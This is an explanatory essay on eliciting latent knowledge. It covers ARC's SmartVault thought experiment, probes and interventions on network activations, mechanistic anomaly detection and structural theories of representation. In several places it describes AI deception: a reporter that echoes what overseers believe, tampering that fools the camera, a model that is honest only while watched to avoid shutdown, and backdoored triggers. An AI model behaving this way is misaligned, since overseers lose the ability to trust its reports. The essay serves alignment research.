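# Structural representation and latent knowledge in AI alignment

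## The problem of getting a model to report what it knows

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report what it knows, including facts that its overseers cannot check for themselves. It is a research problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend. "Latent knowledge" means information about the world that a model uses in its computation but does not necessarily report. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research organisation, posed the problem under this name in December 2021. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced it with a thought experiment about a diamond in a vault, which is still used in most later discussion.

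### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is a building full of sensors, locks and other machinery that protects a diamond from thieves. Its owner can watch the room through a camera, but an AI system operates the machinery because the manoeuvres that would stop a skilled thief are too complicated for a person to plan or follow. The core of the system is a *predictor*, a model trained to forecast what the camera will show if the vault carries out a given sequence of actions, based on the footage so far. People judge how good the forecast footage looks, and another model learns to imitate their judgements. The system then searches through many action sequences and picks one whose forecast looks good.

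The search selects action sequences by the footage they produce, but the owner cares about the diamond. Some sequences keep the thief out. Others let the thief leave with the diamond while a convincing fake sits on the pedestal or the camera keeps showing an untouched room. If the footage is the same, the search does not favor either kind of sequence, and the owner cannot tell which happened because they cannot follow the actions.

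More cameras would help up to a point, but Christiano and colleagues are not satisfied with that remedy, partly because a capable enough system might defeat any fixed set of sensors. They count a human inspector as one more sensor, since in the worst case the system incapacitates the inspector and writes the inspection report itself. They would rather extract the information the predictor already uses. To forecast correctly that the camera will show a diamond after the thief has gone, the predictor must account for whatever made the footage differ from what is in the room. In that sense it seems to "know" about the tampering. ARC puts the word in quotation marks and offers no formal definition of knowledge, only informal criteria for recognising clear cases.

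Anyone can understand the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", and an answer to it is clearly right or wrong. ARC limits the problem to questions of this kind and sets aside borderline cases. An owner who could get honest answers to such questions could reject a plan without understanding how it worked.

### Layers, activations and training

The predictor in the story is a neural network, as are today's language models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe such a network as layers of connected processing units, called neurons because they are loosely inspired by brain cells. Each connection has a strength, its *weight*. An input, such as an image or a passage of text, enters the first layer as numbers. The layer combines them according to its weights and passes new numbers to the next layer, and so on to the output. In an image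 model, the early layers may respond to edges and the later ones to faces. The numbers the units take on for a given input are the *activations*. After training, the weights normally stay fixed while the activations change with each input, so one would look in the activations to find what the network represents about a particular input.

The model learns these intermediate steps during training, which starts from examples and a *loss*, a number that measures how far the output falls short of the desired one. An algorithm called gradient descent finds small changes to the weights that would reduce the loss, makes them, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers choose the examples and the loss, but they don't specify what the layers compute to reduce it.

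Developers train a language model in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict how text continues, using a vast collection of writing. For a leading model, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad information but isn't trained for a particular task. *Fine-tuning* then continues the training with more selective material. Developers may supply examples of the answers they want, or they may reward outputs that human raters prefer, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

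Neither stage of training rewards truth directly. As EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* points out, people often write false things, so the most likely continuation of a text need not be true. Human feedback rewards what raters approve of, whether or not it is true. Developers also reward correct answers in mathematics and programming, but only where a person or program can verify them. A model that says something false may therefore lack the relevant information, or it may have the information and still produce the answer that training favoured, and asking the model does not settle which.

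### Two reporters with the same loss

ARC's first proposal is to add a *reporter* to the predictor. The predictor can be thought of as first working out what is going on and then converting the result into predicted footage. The reporter is a second output that branches off after the first step and converts the same internal states into answers to questions.

The reporter needs training examples, but people can supply answers only for cases easier than the ones that worry them. For example, if a much weaker AI operates the vault, any tampering it attempts will be clumsy and obvious on camera. People can watch and answer questions about what happened, and the developers can fine-tune the reporter to match their answers. The developers hope that a reporter that is right about easy cases will also be right about hard ones. There is some reason to expect this, because the predictor has already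 had to work out what is going on, and translating the result into words might be the most natural way for the reporter to answer.

To show how the hope could fail, ARC supposes that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows mark what depends on what and probabilities say how strongly. The human who labels the examples reasons with a Bayes net too, but a different one. The human's might contain a variable for the location of the diamond, with values such as "inside the vault", "in the robber's bag" and "out of the country". The predictor's might contain a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. (ARC does not think real networks are this tidy. Its argument is that a training method worth trusting should not break down in so simple a case.)

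One reporter that training could produce is the *direct translator*, which maps the predictor's own picture of the world into human terms. It finds the diamond among the predictor's points in space and answers with whichever of the human's options covers that point.

Another reporter is the *human simulator*, which ignores nearly everything the predictor has computed. It runs only the footage, the actions and the forecast footage through a copy of the human's reasoning, and gives the answer a person would give after seeing them.

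Put the same question to both, "Is the diamond still in the vault?", and the answers run as follows.

| What happens | What the human concludes from the footage | Direct translator | Human simulator | Usable for training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the thief | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond in full view | No | No | No | Yes |
| The thief covers the camera clumsily and takes the diamond | No | No | No | Yes |
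| The thief takes the diamond and the footage shows nothing wrong | Yes | No | Yes | No, because people would mislabel it |

The two reporters differ only in the last row. The same thing that makes that case dangerous also keeps it out of the training data.

If the developers keep only training cases where the predictor and the human are both right, the training data do not favour a direct translator over a human simulator. For a training case $x$, let $o(x)$ be what the human sees and $z(x)$ the predictor's internal state. Let $H(o)$ be the human's conclusion and $T(z)$ the direct translation of the predictor's state. The label is the human's conclusion, $H(o(x))$. The human simulator also outputs $H(o(x))$, so its loss is zero. The direct translator outputs $T(z(x))$, which matches the label whenever the predictor and the human are both right, so its loss on these cases is also zero. Which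 reporter emerges therefore depends on other features of the training process, such as a tendency towards simpler functions.

Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. When the human gets a case wrong, training penalises the direct translator for giving the true answer but does not penalise the human simulator, which reproduces the mistake. The two would still tie if the labels were perfect, and Christiano and colleagues treat labelling errors as the lesser difficulty. They see several promising ways to reduce them, such as penalising only answers that are unambiguously worse than an alternative, or training a critic to point out how the human might have erred.

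Using better-informed labellers does not obviously stop a reporter from learning to imitate a person instead of reporting what the model knows. Suppose a trusted person operates the vault, deliberately tries to fool the other people watching, and then labels the footage. The operator knows that the camera is compromised because they chose the software flaw used to compromise it, whereas an observer might check for a dozen other flaws and find nothing. A reporter that imitates the observer now gets some training cases wrong. But a reporter that imitates a more thorough person, one who checks for every flaw that any human could have thought of, gets them all right. That reporter would still miss an attack that relied on physics no human understands. ARC considers further schemes in which AI assistants extend what people understand, and finds a similar counterexample to each.

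If training produces the human simulator, the reporter doesn't help the owner. It gives a reassuring answer about any plan that would fool a person watching the footage, so the search can still select such a plan.

The same difficulty arises without a vault. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes a language model that people reward for true answers. If the questioner makes no mistakes, the model earns the same reward for telling the truth as for telling the questioner what the questioner thinks is true. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a proposal to train language models under overseers of varying strength, restates the problem using the same pair of reporters.

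The Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the problem to outsiders in early 2022 with a prize contest, receiving 197 proposals and awarding $274,000. ARC wanted promising ideas as much as finished solutions. In the original report, Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that a solution covering the worst case exists. *ARC's first technical report* describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, which becomes harder under *ontology mismatch*, where the AI's concepts do not line up with human ones.

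### Reading the activations

If answers alone cannot separate the two reporters, one might look inside the predictor instead. Christiano and colleagues consider a very simple case in which a single neuron represents whether the diamond is in the room, so one can read the neuron without training a reporter. Even in this case, they note, the neuron might track whether a *human would think* the diamond is in the room. Real networks also tend to spread information over many neurons, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

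The usual tool for finding such information is a *probe*, a small separate model that learns to predict some property from a network's activations. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of testing whether the first hidden layer of a translation model carries information about whether its input is English or French. We run many sentences in both languages through the model and record that layer's activations. The probe predicts the language from these activations, and we adjust the probe (not the translation model) whenever it is wrong. If the activations carried no information about the language, the probe's errors would stay high.

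Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of networks, write the simplest kind, a linear probe, as

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b),$$

where $h$ is the list of activations at some layer, $W$ and $b$ are numbers that the probe learns, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction $\hat{y}$. Researchers tend to prefer probes this simple because a powerful one can manufacture a result. Given enough flexibility, a probe may work the property out for itself from raw ingredients, or fit noise. One safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its success on the real labels says little about the network.

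Even a simple probe that passes that test shows only that the information can be read from the network's activations. For example, a probe that accurately classifies the current word as a noun or a verb doesn't show that the network represents grammatical categories. As *Beyond Decodability* (2026) explains, the probe may be relying mainly on which word it is. The activations carry the word's identity, and particular words mostly belong to particular categories, so the probe can infer the category from the word. It would then be just as accurate if nothing in the network dealt with grammar.

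To find out whether a network uses some piece of information, researchers turn to *interventions*: they change the activations deliberately and see what happens to the output. One way is to erase. If a linear probe for a yes-or-no property reads it along a direction $w$ in the space of activations, the experimenter can replace $h$ with

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

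which removes the part of $h$ that lies along $w$ and leaves the rest alone. If the network then does worse at its task, the erased part was probably doing some work. Another way is to transplant. The experimenter runs the network on an input that has the property, copies the relevant part of the activations, and pastes it into a run on an input that lacks the property. An output that shifts accordingly is evidence that the network uses what the probe found.

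Neither test is conclusive. Barez and colleagues caution that an unchanged output does not prove that the information is unused, because the network may hold a second copy or reach the same result another way. Erasure can also leave traces of the information or damage neighbouring information.

Even a probe that seems to detect truth can pick up information other than what the network uses to answer. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied one such probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open language model from Google, while the model judged factual statements under an instruction to answer deceptively. They broke the activations down into thousands of component features and ranked the features twice, once by how closely each lined up with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's True-or-False answer was to it. Only 12 of the top 100 features appeared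 on both lists. Removing features that ranked high on both flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on the number removed. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

Some of that gap is built in, because the shared features were by definition ones to which the answer was sensitive. The gap also shrank, to about 12% against 8.5%, when the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. The result also comes from only one probe in one model. Still, the probe-only features moved the probe's reading considerably more than the shared features did, while moving the model's answers less.

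A probe used as an alarm only has to go off at the right times, so it doesn't matter whether the network uses the direction the probe has found. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment on models with a planted trigger, which behave normally until the trigger appears and then switch to harmful behaviour. A simple probe separated triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly, which is enough for an alarm. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) accepts that a correlation may be acceptable if it carries over to the cases where one will rely on it. In ELK, no human can label those cases, so nobody can directly test whether the correlation holds there. Any confidence that it will must come from some understanding of what the internal state is and why it correlated with the fact in the first place.

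A probe on the SmartVault's predictor could give the right answer about the diamond in every case people can check, and it could still be unclear what the probe is reading. The state it reads might concern the diamond or what an onlooker would believe about the diamond, or it might be a pattern in the vault's commands that has so far happened to accompany a diamond on the pedestal. This raises the question of what, beyond a correlation between the state and the fact, it would take for the predictor to *know* the fact. One answer is that the state must belong to a *structural representation*, an internal structure whose relations match relations in the world and which the system uses because they match. Another is that the state's function is what matters, whether or not the state resembles anything. A third is that we can recognise the clear cases well enough without a definition.

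## The view that knowledge can be recognised without a definition

ARC set out to solve ELK without first defining knowledge, and Christiano and colleagues don't expect to state the problem formally until somebody has solved it. They still rely on the idea of knowledge to state their goal, which is that the trained model, when asked a question, should not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than some other answer. The model should also run about as fast as the original, predict about as well, and take a similar amount of computation to train.

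A definition of knowledge is useful for settling disagreements about particular cases, and ARC holds that no such disagreement had yet arisen. For every training method under consideration in 2021, someone could describe a situation in which the reporter gives a plainly false answer and nobody doubts that the predictor had the correct information. A better theory of knowledge would not have fixed any of those methods. If researchers find a method whose only apparent failures are debatable, they will have made a lot of progress, and they can argue about definitions at that point.

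### The builder and the breaker

ARC looks for such situations by playing a two-role game. The *builder* proposes a way of training the reporter. The *breaker* describes a possible world in which it might fail, including how the predictor works internally. The builder says which reporter they hope to get in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead. The builder can then ask for more detail, or argue that the breaker's world makes no sense or that training would find the good reporter. If that fails, the builder needs a new method. The SmartVault story was one round of this game, in which the builder proposed training on easy questions and the breaker answered with two mismatched Bayes nets and the human simulator.

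The breaker's scenario only has to be possible, not likely, because the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants a method that works however the predictor turns out. Christiano and colleagues fear that a method suited to human-level AI could stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to find another. ARC still describes its research method this way, and acknowledges that it may miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic networks. This limitation matters particularly for ELK, because the way real networks organise information might make their knowledge easy to find.

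To win a round, the breaker has to argue that the model understood the question, that its answer was unambiguously wrong, and that it knew the answer was wrong. Only the last claim requires the missing definition of knowledge. ARC's rule of thumb is to look for a model that correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while reporting that the event didn't happen. In the vault example, such a model would correctly predict the footage after a theft but report that no theft had occurred.

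### Narrow questions

People can recognise knowledge without a definition only in clear cases, so ARC limits itself to questions like the one about the diamond. It calls this *narrow* elicitation. The person asking a narrow question already understands it, and the answer would be unambiguous to anyone who understood what had happened. The AI doesn't have to explain new concepts or report events so far beyond human understanding that nobody would know to ask about them.

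In one of ARC's examples, an AI describes the world in terms of constantly changing fundamental fields, and someone asks it, "Is this the same chair I was sitting on a minute ago?" The AI should say yes, even though its physics may contain no lasting objects. In the human's picture, the chair at 7:06 looks like the chair at 7:05 because it is the same chair and nothing has happened to it. If somebody had swapped the chair for a lookalike at 7:05, that explanation would be plainly wrong, since the chair would look the same only because someone chose a matching replacement. If somebody had replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time, it would be harder to say whether it was the "same" chair, but the explanation would still be false. ARC cares about whether the explanation is true, so it does not need to settle what makes two chairs the same.

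In another example, the overseers believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while the AI knows about viruses. Ten people fall ill after a party. ARC would like the AI to say that miasma was present, since something real causes the pattern that people attribute to miasma. If a bioterrorist had used the guest list to poison everyone, the AI should not blame miasma, because the poison only happened to produce the same pattern. But ARC would not accept a case about miasma as a counterexample to a training method, because the human theory is too poor to make the right answer unambiguous.

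Whether a question is narrow therefore depends on the quality of the human concept behind it. This is a little worrying, because people cannot always tell when their concepts are poor. For example, a physician who believed in miasma would presumably have thought questions about it were clear.

Christiano and colleagues think that narrow answers may still be enough for safety. If AI systems keep people safe and give them time to grow wiser, they can answer the harder questions later. If it becomes debatable whether the people on camera are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong. The overseers need to know whether people look safe because they are safe or because, say, the camera is pointing at a video of them.

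### The criteria for knowledge

An appendix to ARC's report, headed "What does 'knowledge' mean?", lists the features that would together make a convincing case that a model knew better. Suppose the thief has taken the diamond, the camera shows a convincing fake image, and the reporter answers yes to "Is the diamond on the pedestal?"

The question must be unambiguously about something in the world, which ARC calls $Z$. Here, $Z$ is whether the diamond is on the pedestal. The question must have the same straightforward reading in this case and in the relevant training examples. The model's answer must also be very different from the better one. If the question is about a quantity, the two answers must differ by much more than the uncertainty about that quantity.

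$Z$ must have observable effects that the human roughly understands, although other things may also affect the observations. The owner knows how a diamond comes to appear on camera, but does not need to know every way of corrupting a camera.

The AI must understand everything relevant about how the human uses language. It can predict what people would say about the relevant concepts, including in hypothetical cases, and if answering correctly lowered its loss, it would do so wherever the human could work out $Z$. This rules out the explanation that the AI had the information but misunderstood the question.

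$Z$ must also matter to the loss, meaning that the best output depends on $Z$ and that different outputs would have scored very differently if $Z$ had been different.

The next criterion is the most important. Some feature of the AI's computation must be robustly correlated with $Z$, and that correlation must cause the model's lower loss. The last criterion concerns the disputed input. The model's output on that input must score much better than it would have if the reporter's false answer had been the better one, and the same feature must be the reason.

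A probe can give evidence that a feature is correlated with the diamond's presence. It is harder to show that the feature lowers the loss because it tracks the diamond, and erasing the feature to see whether predictions get worse is not quite enough. Suppose a lamp comes on whenever the diamond is on the pedestal, and the predictor has a feature that it uses only to forecast how bright the room will be. That feature is correlated with the diamond, and erasing it makes the forecasts worse, but it lowers the loss because it tracks the lamp. An experimenter would have to switch the lamp on with the diamond gone and see which of the two the feature follows.

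ARC does not specify the range of cases in which a correlation must hold to count as "robust". A feature that responds to some pattern in the vault's commands could be useful and correlate perfectly with the diamond's presence in the training cases, yet fail in burglaries unlike any of them.

Requiring the feature to improve the prediction on the disputed input helps, but read literally, this requirement suits the question "Has someone tampered with the camera?" better than the question about the diamond. If the fake footage is perfect, the forecast "the camera will show a diamond" is equally accurate whether or not the diamond is there, so information about the diamond's location doesn't improve the prediction on this input. Information about the tampering does, because if the thief had taken the diamond and left the camera alone, the same forecast would have been wrong.

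This does not refute ARC, which asks only for "some kind of counterfactual" and does not treat the criteria as necessary conditions. ARC does not treat them as sufficient either, since a builder may still argue that a model meeting all of them didn't really know. It leaves the final decision to human judgment.

### From useful features to a translated picture

The criteria concern one fact and one useful feature that goes with it, but the direct translator needs each variable in the human's Bayes net to correspond to some function of the predictor's variables.

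The answers fit together only if the translation preserves relations. If the translated picture puts the diamond in the thief's bag and the bag in a van, it must also put the diamond in the van. A collection of features that each track one fact doesn't guarantee this. The predictor might have one feature that correlates with "the diamond is on the pedestal" and another that correlates with "the diamond is in the bag", each useful in training. If an unfamiliar plan activated both, there would be no single picture to translate.

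ARC could reply that the criteria help people judge whether the model knew, and that the Bayes net is only a test case in which nobody would doubt that it did. That is consistent, but it suggests that such cases are clear because ARC has built structure into them. We feel sure that the predictor knows where the diamond is because ARC has stipulated a variable for every point in space, from which the predictor works out the footage. We would be much less sure if we knew only that some feature varied with the diamond's position and improved the predictions. So people seem to recognise knowledge confidently in ARC's examples partly because they assume that knowing requires an internal structure that matches the world.

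### Whether people can judge the hard cases

ELK is a problem because people cannot always tell what is going on. Human judgment may therefore seem a strange test of what a model knows, since it could fail in just the cases where the question matters.

ARC has a good answer within its own game. The vault's owner sees only the footage and the actions, but a researcher judging a counterexample knows the whole scenario because the breaker invented it. Suppose the breaker imagines that the vault corrupts the camera's memory through some fact about transistors that no human understands. The researcher doesn't have to understand that fact either, as long as the breaker stipulates that the predictor relied on it to get the forecast right.

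The answer works less well when the task is to accept a method. Christiano and colleagues are looking for a training strategy to which they can find no counterexample despite trying hard, but they might miss one because they lack imagination. Also, nobody can stipulate what goes on inside a real network. A person who inspects a trained predictor is in much the same position as the owner, except that they can also look at the many numbers inside it.

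This view comes up in ARC's own work when it imagines giving people the predictor's entire model of the world. ARC compares this to aliens handing us the code of the simulation we live in. Once someone found the right match between the code and familiar objects, it might be obvious that the match was right. ARC still wants to describe how people would recognise a correct match, for any model they might receive. It is content to reject methods by recognising clear failures, but it wants something more explicit before relying on people to recognise a success.

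### Asking why the diamond appears

The chair example already suggested another approach, which is to ask why things look the way they do rather than what the model knows. By late 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was working almost entirely on this idea. In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Christiano starts from a set of cases in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault. In the predictor's forecasts for these cases, several cameras show the same diamond from consistent angles, and it hardly changes from one moment to the next. Something about the network's weights and the inputs must produce this very specific pattern. A *mechanistic explanation* would describe how the computation produces the pattern, without reference to how training shaped the network. If researchers can find one, they can ask whether it still applies on a new input.

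If the predictor simulates physics, the explanation might be that light bounces off a stable arrangement of atoms. Suppose a thief then swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture doesn't change, but the explanation no longer applies, because the atoms did not stay in place. Even a replica that matched the diamond atom for atom would be an anomaly.

Here $f(x)$ is a number that measures some property of the model's output, such as how safe the diamond will appear, and $\mathbb{E}[f]$ is its average over the trusted cases. For a new input $x^*$, mechanistic anomaly detection aims to find how much of the difference $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ the usual reasons account for. Unlike ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for strange inputs, it looks for strange processing, which can occur on an ordinary-looking input.

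A real explanation would contain many separate reasons, and tampering might be a very rare one among them. In the simplest version, the reasons do not overlap and have probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$. The researchers choose a small number $\varepsilon$, larger than the share of the trusted cases that tampering could account for. They then treat a set of reasons $S$ as plausibly the good ones if it covers nearly everything:

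$$\sum_{k \in S} p_k \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon)\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_k.$$

If even one such set fails to explain the new forecast, they treat it as suspect. Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in 95% of the cases, the vault stopped a thief in 4.99%, and tampering explains the remaining 0.01%. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1%, a set can leave out tampering but not the stopped thefts, so the test flags a new case of tampering and passes a new case of a stopped theft.

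But if attempted thefts were almost absent from the trusted cases, a set could leave out the stopped thefts too, and a brilliant new defence would look as suspicious as a fake image. In a comment on the AI Alignment Forum copy (paulfchristiano, 2022), Vaniver thought this was the typical important case, because people will want the AI to do things for unusual reasons. Christiano treats it as a severe problem. One partial reply is that an AI restricted to familiar mechanisms could still outperform people. Another is that in some uses it is enough to flag an unusual case and have someone look at it.

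Christiano's more ambitious reply uses two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. When a new defence works, both sensors look normal because the diamond is safe, but when a thief tampers with both, they look normal because of the tampering. One could therefore look for the latest point at which the causal histories of the two readings meet, and accept any causal route through that point, however unusual its beginning. Whether this works depends on details of the notion of "explanation" that ARC had not settled, and ARC gave the idea lower priority.

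One advantage of the change of approach is that nobody has to label the hard cases or say where the network represents the diamond. The method might also catch a model that gives honest forecasts during training, because it expects to be shut down otherwise, but false ones once it is in use, since different mechanisms would produce the two kinds of forecast. Overseers also don't have to predict what will trigger the bad behaviour. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) gives flattery as an example of a trigger they could miss, because a model may learn effects of flattery on its supervisors that they are unaware of.

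Human judgment still has a part, though a smaller one. Someone has to vouch for the trusted cases and set an upper bound on how much undetected tampering they contain. Some of Christiano's proposed test problems also reintroduce the question of what a model knows. In one, a character in a story gets a factual question wrong, and the task is to tell whether the *model* doesn't know the answer or thinks that the *character* doesn't. To score a detector on that problem, researchers need another way to find out what the model knows.

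The approach also assumes a good deal of structure. The explanation has to divide naturally into parts, like the terms of a sum. If any division were allowed, one could always construct a set of reasons that gives the desired verdict. The two-sensor proposal also identifies "the diamond is safe" by its place among causes and effects inside the predictor, which is close to how a structural account of knowledge would identify it.

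### From explanations to estimates

All of this depends on finding explanations, and ARC had no adequate definition of one in 2022. Its recent work attacks that problem through a more measurable goal. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) begins with a detector $C$ that marks a model's outputs as catastrophic (1) or not (0), and trains the model $M$ to avoid outputs marked 1. A model cleverer than the detector could fool it, so ARC would add an anomaly detector $A$, which gives 1 whenever $C$ gives 0 for an unusual reason. Training would then minimise

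$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\max\{C(M(x)),\,A(x)\}\big],$$

where $D$ is a distribution of inputs that a second process keeps adjusting to provoke failures. This is the 2022 idea again, but it now occupies a footnote. Most of the piece is about estimating how often a network produces some output without simply running it many times.

Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the risk only by running the network would take around $10^{18}$ runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in all. ARC's proposed standard is that, given a suitable explanation of the network, an estimate based on its structure should be at least as accurate as random sampling that uses a similar amount of computation.

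The estimate must also be "mechanistic", which ARC again does not define formally. Loosely, it must follow from the network's structure rather than from generalising over examples. Suppose a crude structural argument puts a network's average output at 0, but someone tries a hundred of the $2^n$ possible inputs and the network outputs 1 on all of them. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator with no structural reason to extend the pattern would estimate $100/2^n$. ARC says its opinions about what counts as mechanistic are strong enough to guide research, and it said much the same about knowledge in 2021. The difference is that anyone can check whether an estimate is accurate. The explanations themselves may be as long and unreadable as the network, because only an algorithm has to use them.

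So far the results concern simple networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) covers multilayer perceptrons, a basic kind of layered network, with random weights. When these networks are wide, ARC's method estimates their average output more accurately than sampling does, without running them. ARC compares this to part of the base case in a proof by induction and expects the next step, extending the method to trained networks, to be much harder. A network with random weights has not learned anything about diamonds or cameras, so the result does not yet apply directly to ELK.

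David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), examined the prospects in a series of posts. One difficulty raised in the discussion under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) is that a search for explanations, with its limited capacity, would have to explain a model's scheming while ignoring countless other things that, like scheming, do nothing for performance in training. In a 2026 comment, someone who had returned to ARC claimed much clearer answers to most of these questions. ARC has also argued that finding explanations is a fairly modest aim, so if it proves intractable, other attempts to understand networks also face an important obstacle.

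In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who came back to ARC as executive director in 2026, describes the programme as two bets: that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. Christiano thinks the first is very likely true and gives the second less than even odds. Christiano estimates about a 10% chance that ARC reaches its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. Christiano still believes that explanations would let developers train a model on the causes of what the sensors show, but says that ARC has spent little time on this recently because finding explanations at all is probably the bottleneck.

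## The view that knowing means using an internal structure that matches the world

In ARC's clearest examples, the predictor contains a picture of the room whose parts are related to each other in the same way as the parts of the room. Many philosophers of mind think something like this makes an internal state a representation. On their view, a state represents something because it belongs to a structure whose relations match relations in the world, and because the system relies on that match to get something done.

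These philosophers write mostly about brains, and about representation rather than knowledge. A chart can represent a coast inaccurately, so representing something isn't enough for knowing it. To turn the view into an account of knowing, we have to add that the structure matches the world well, at least in the part that bears on the question.

### A mapping that preserves relations

Philosophers call the internal state that does the representing the *vehicle*, and what it represents its *content*. Let $X$ be a set of vehicles and $Y$ a set of things in the world. Let $R$ be a relation that can hold between two vehicles, and $S$ a relation that can hold between two things. There is a *structural correspondence* if some function $f$ assigns a thing in $Y$ to each vehicle in $X$, leaves nothing in $Y$ out, and satisfies

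$$R(x_1, x_2) \iff S\big(f(x_1), f(x_2)\big)$$

for every pair of vehicles. Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, gives the condition in this form, following the philosopher Nicholas Shea.

$R$ and $S$ can be different relations. On a sea chart, for example, one patch of blue may be darker than another exactly when the water it represents is deeper. Real matches are seldom perfect, so Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, define a looser correspondence that has to hold for only some of the items involved. This makes it possible to ask how good a match is.

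The idea goes back at least to Frank Ramsey, who in an essay published posthumously in 1931 described beliefs as maps by which we steer. Chris Swoyer gave it a modern form in 1991, emphasizing that we can reason about a stand-in and apply the conclusions to the real thing. Robert Cummins had already described computers whose changes of state mirror changes in the world, and he later argued that map-like resemblance determines what a representation is about. In 2004 Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie tied the resemblance to the way a system interprets its own states. William Ramsey asked in 2007 what a state must do to count as a representation, and argued that map-like structures qualify but mere detectors do not. Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski added in 2017 that the resemblance can itself cause success, in that changing how close it is would change how well the system does. Shea gave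 the most detailed account of what it takes for a system to *exploit* a correspondence.

These writers disagree about the details, but Lee and Calder (2023) summarised what most of them share. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) quotes their three conditions: a system undertakes some task, such as getting to a place; the outcome depends on a component of the system that structurally resembles things relevant to the task; and success depends on how close that resemblance is.

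The standard example is the place cells in a rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. Each place cell fires most when the rat is in one particular spot. Cells for adjacent spots excite each other strongly, so they tend to fire together. Here $R$ is "tends to fire together with" and $S$ is "is near to". In several models of how mammals plan routes, the network of place cells also runs while disconnected from current sensory input, and the brain uses the network's pattern of connections to find the shortest way to a goal. If the models are right, all three conditions hold. The rat has a task, the plan depends on the network, and a network that linked cells for distant spots would produce bad plans.

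### Why a match alone is too cheap

Structural correspondences are everywhere, and we can construct new ones at will. In *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, Maley imagines making a thermometer by assigning temperatures at random to the heights of a column of liquid, so that 0 °C goes with 12 cm, 1 °C with 44 cm, 2 °C with 5 cm, and so on. The heights don't rise steadily with temperature, but we can define a relation between them, "precedes", by stipulating that 12 cm precedes 44 cm, 44 cm precedes 5 cm, and so on up the temperature scale. "Precedes" then matches "is colder than" perfectly.

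The same method works for almost anything. Given any collection of states with at least as many members as there are things to represent, we can choose any $f$ that covers all those things and define $R$ to hold between two states whenever $S$ holds between the things assigned to them. The condition is then true by definition. If correspondence were enough, the atoms in the SmartVault's door would represent both the diamond's location and the London Underground. The mathematician Max Newman raised a version of this worry in 1928.

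One could respond by limiting which mappings and relations count. Structural theorists mostly ask instead whether the system uses the correspondence, and Williams, drawing on Shea, splits that question into two.

*Causal sensitivity* is the condition that later processing responds to the internal relations. Shea's example is the colour of neurons. Suppose neurons differ slightly in hue and can be paired with objects around a person so that the differences in hue match a relation among the objects. Nobody would think the hues represent that relation, partly because nothing in the brain takes the difference in colour between two neurons as an input.

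To use a structure, later processing must depend on the relations between states, not just respond to each state separately. Artiga discusses a cell in a cricket's ear that fires when a hunting bat's ultrasound is present and otherwise stays quiet. Suppose the cell fires 50 times faster when it is "on". Pairing that ratio with the ratio between the frequencies of ultrasound and ordinary noise gives a small structural correspondence. If an injection changed the cell's ratio to 100, but the cell still switched on and off at the right times, the cricket would escape from bats just as well. Its escape depends on which state the cell is in, not on the relation between the two states.

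The primary visual cortex may be a more surprising case because its layout looks very much like a map, with neighbouring cells responding to neighbouring parts of the visual field. But one explanation is that the cells with the most connections between them sit close together because short connections save energy. If that is the only reason, moving some cells while keeping their connections would not change the animal's vision. The layout would then represent nothing, even though the cells themselves carry plenty of information.

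*Success relevance* is the condition that success at the task depends on how well the internal relations match the target. This condition is needed because a structure that later processing is sensitive to will still match many things. In Williams's example, distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. The frog's brain may well be sensitive to the distances between its patterns of activity, but their match with the asteroids doesn't help the frog catch flies, so it doesn't explain the frog's success.

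The asteroids are easy to dismiss because they have nothing to do with flies, but two candidate targets are harder to tell apart when they match each other. Williams points out that a structure inside a language model might match the similarities between colours only because it matches the way people use colour words, which in turn reflects the colours. ELK has the same problem, because in ordinary cases a structure in the SmartVault's predictor would match both the room and an onlooker's beliefs about it. The predictor's success can distinguish the two only if some forecast depends on the difference. For example, if a second camera will film the thief outside with the diamond, a predictor that relied on what people watching the vault believe would get that footage wrong.

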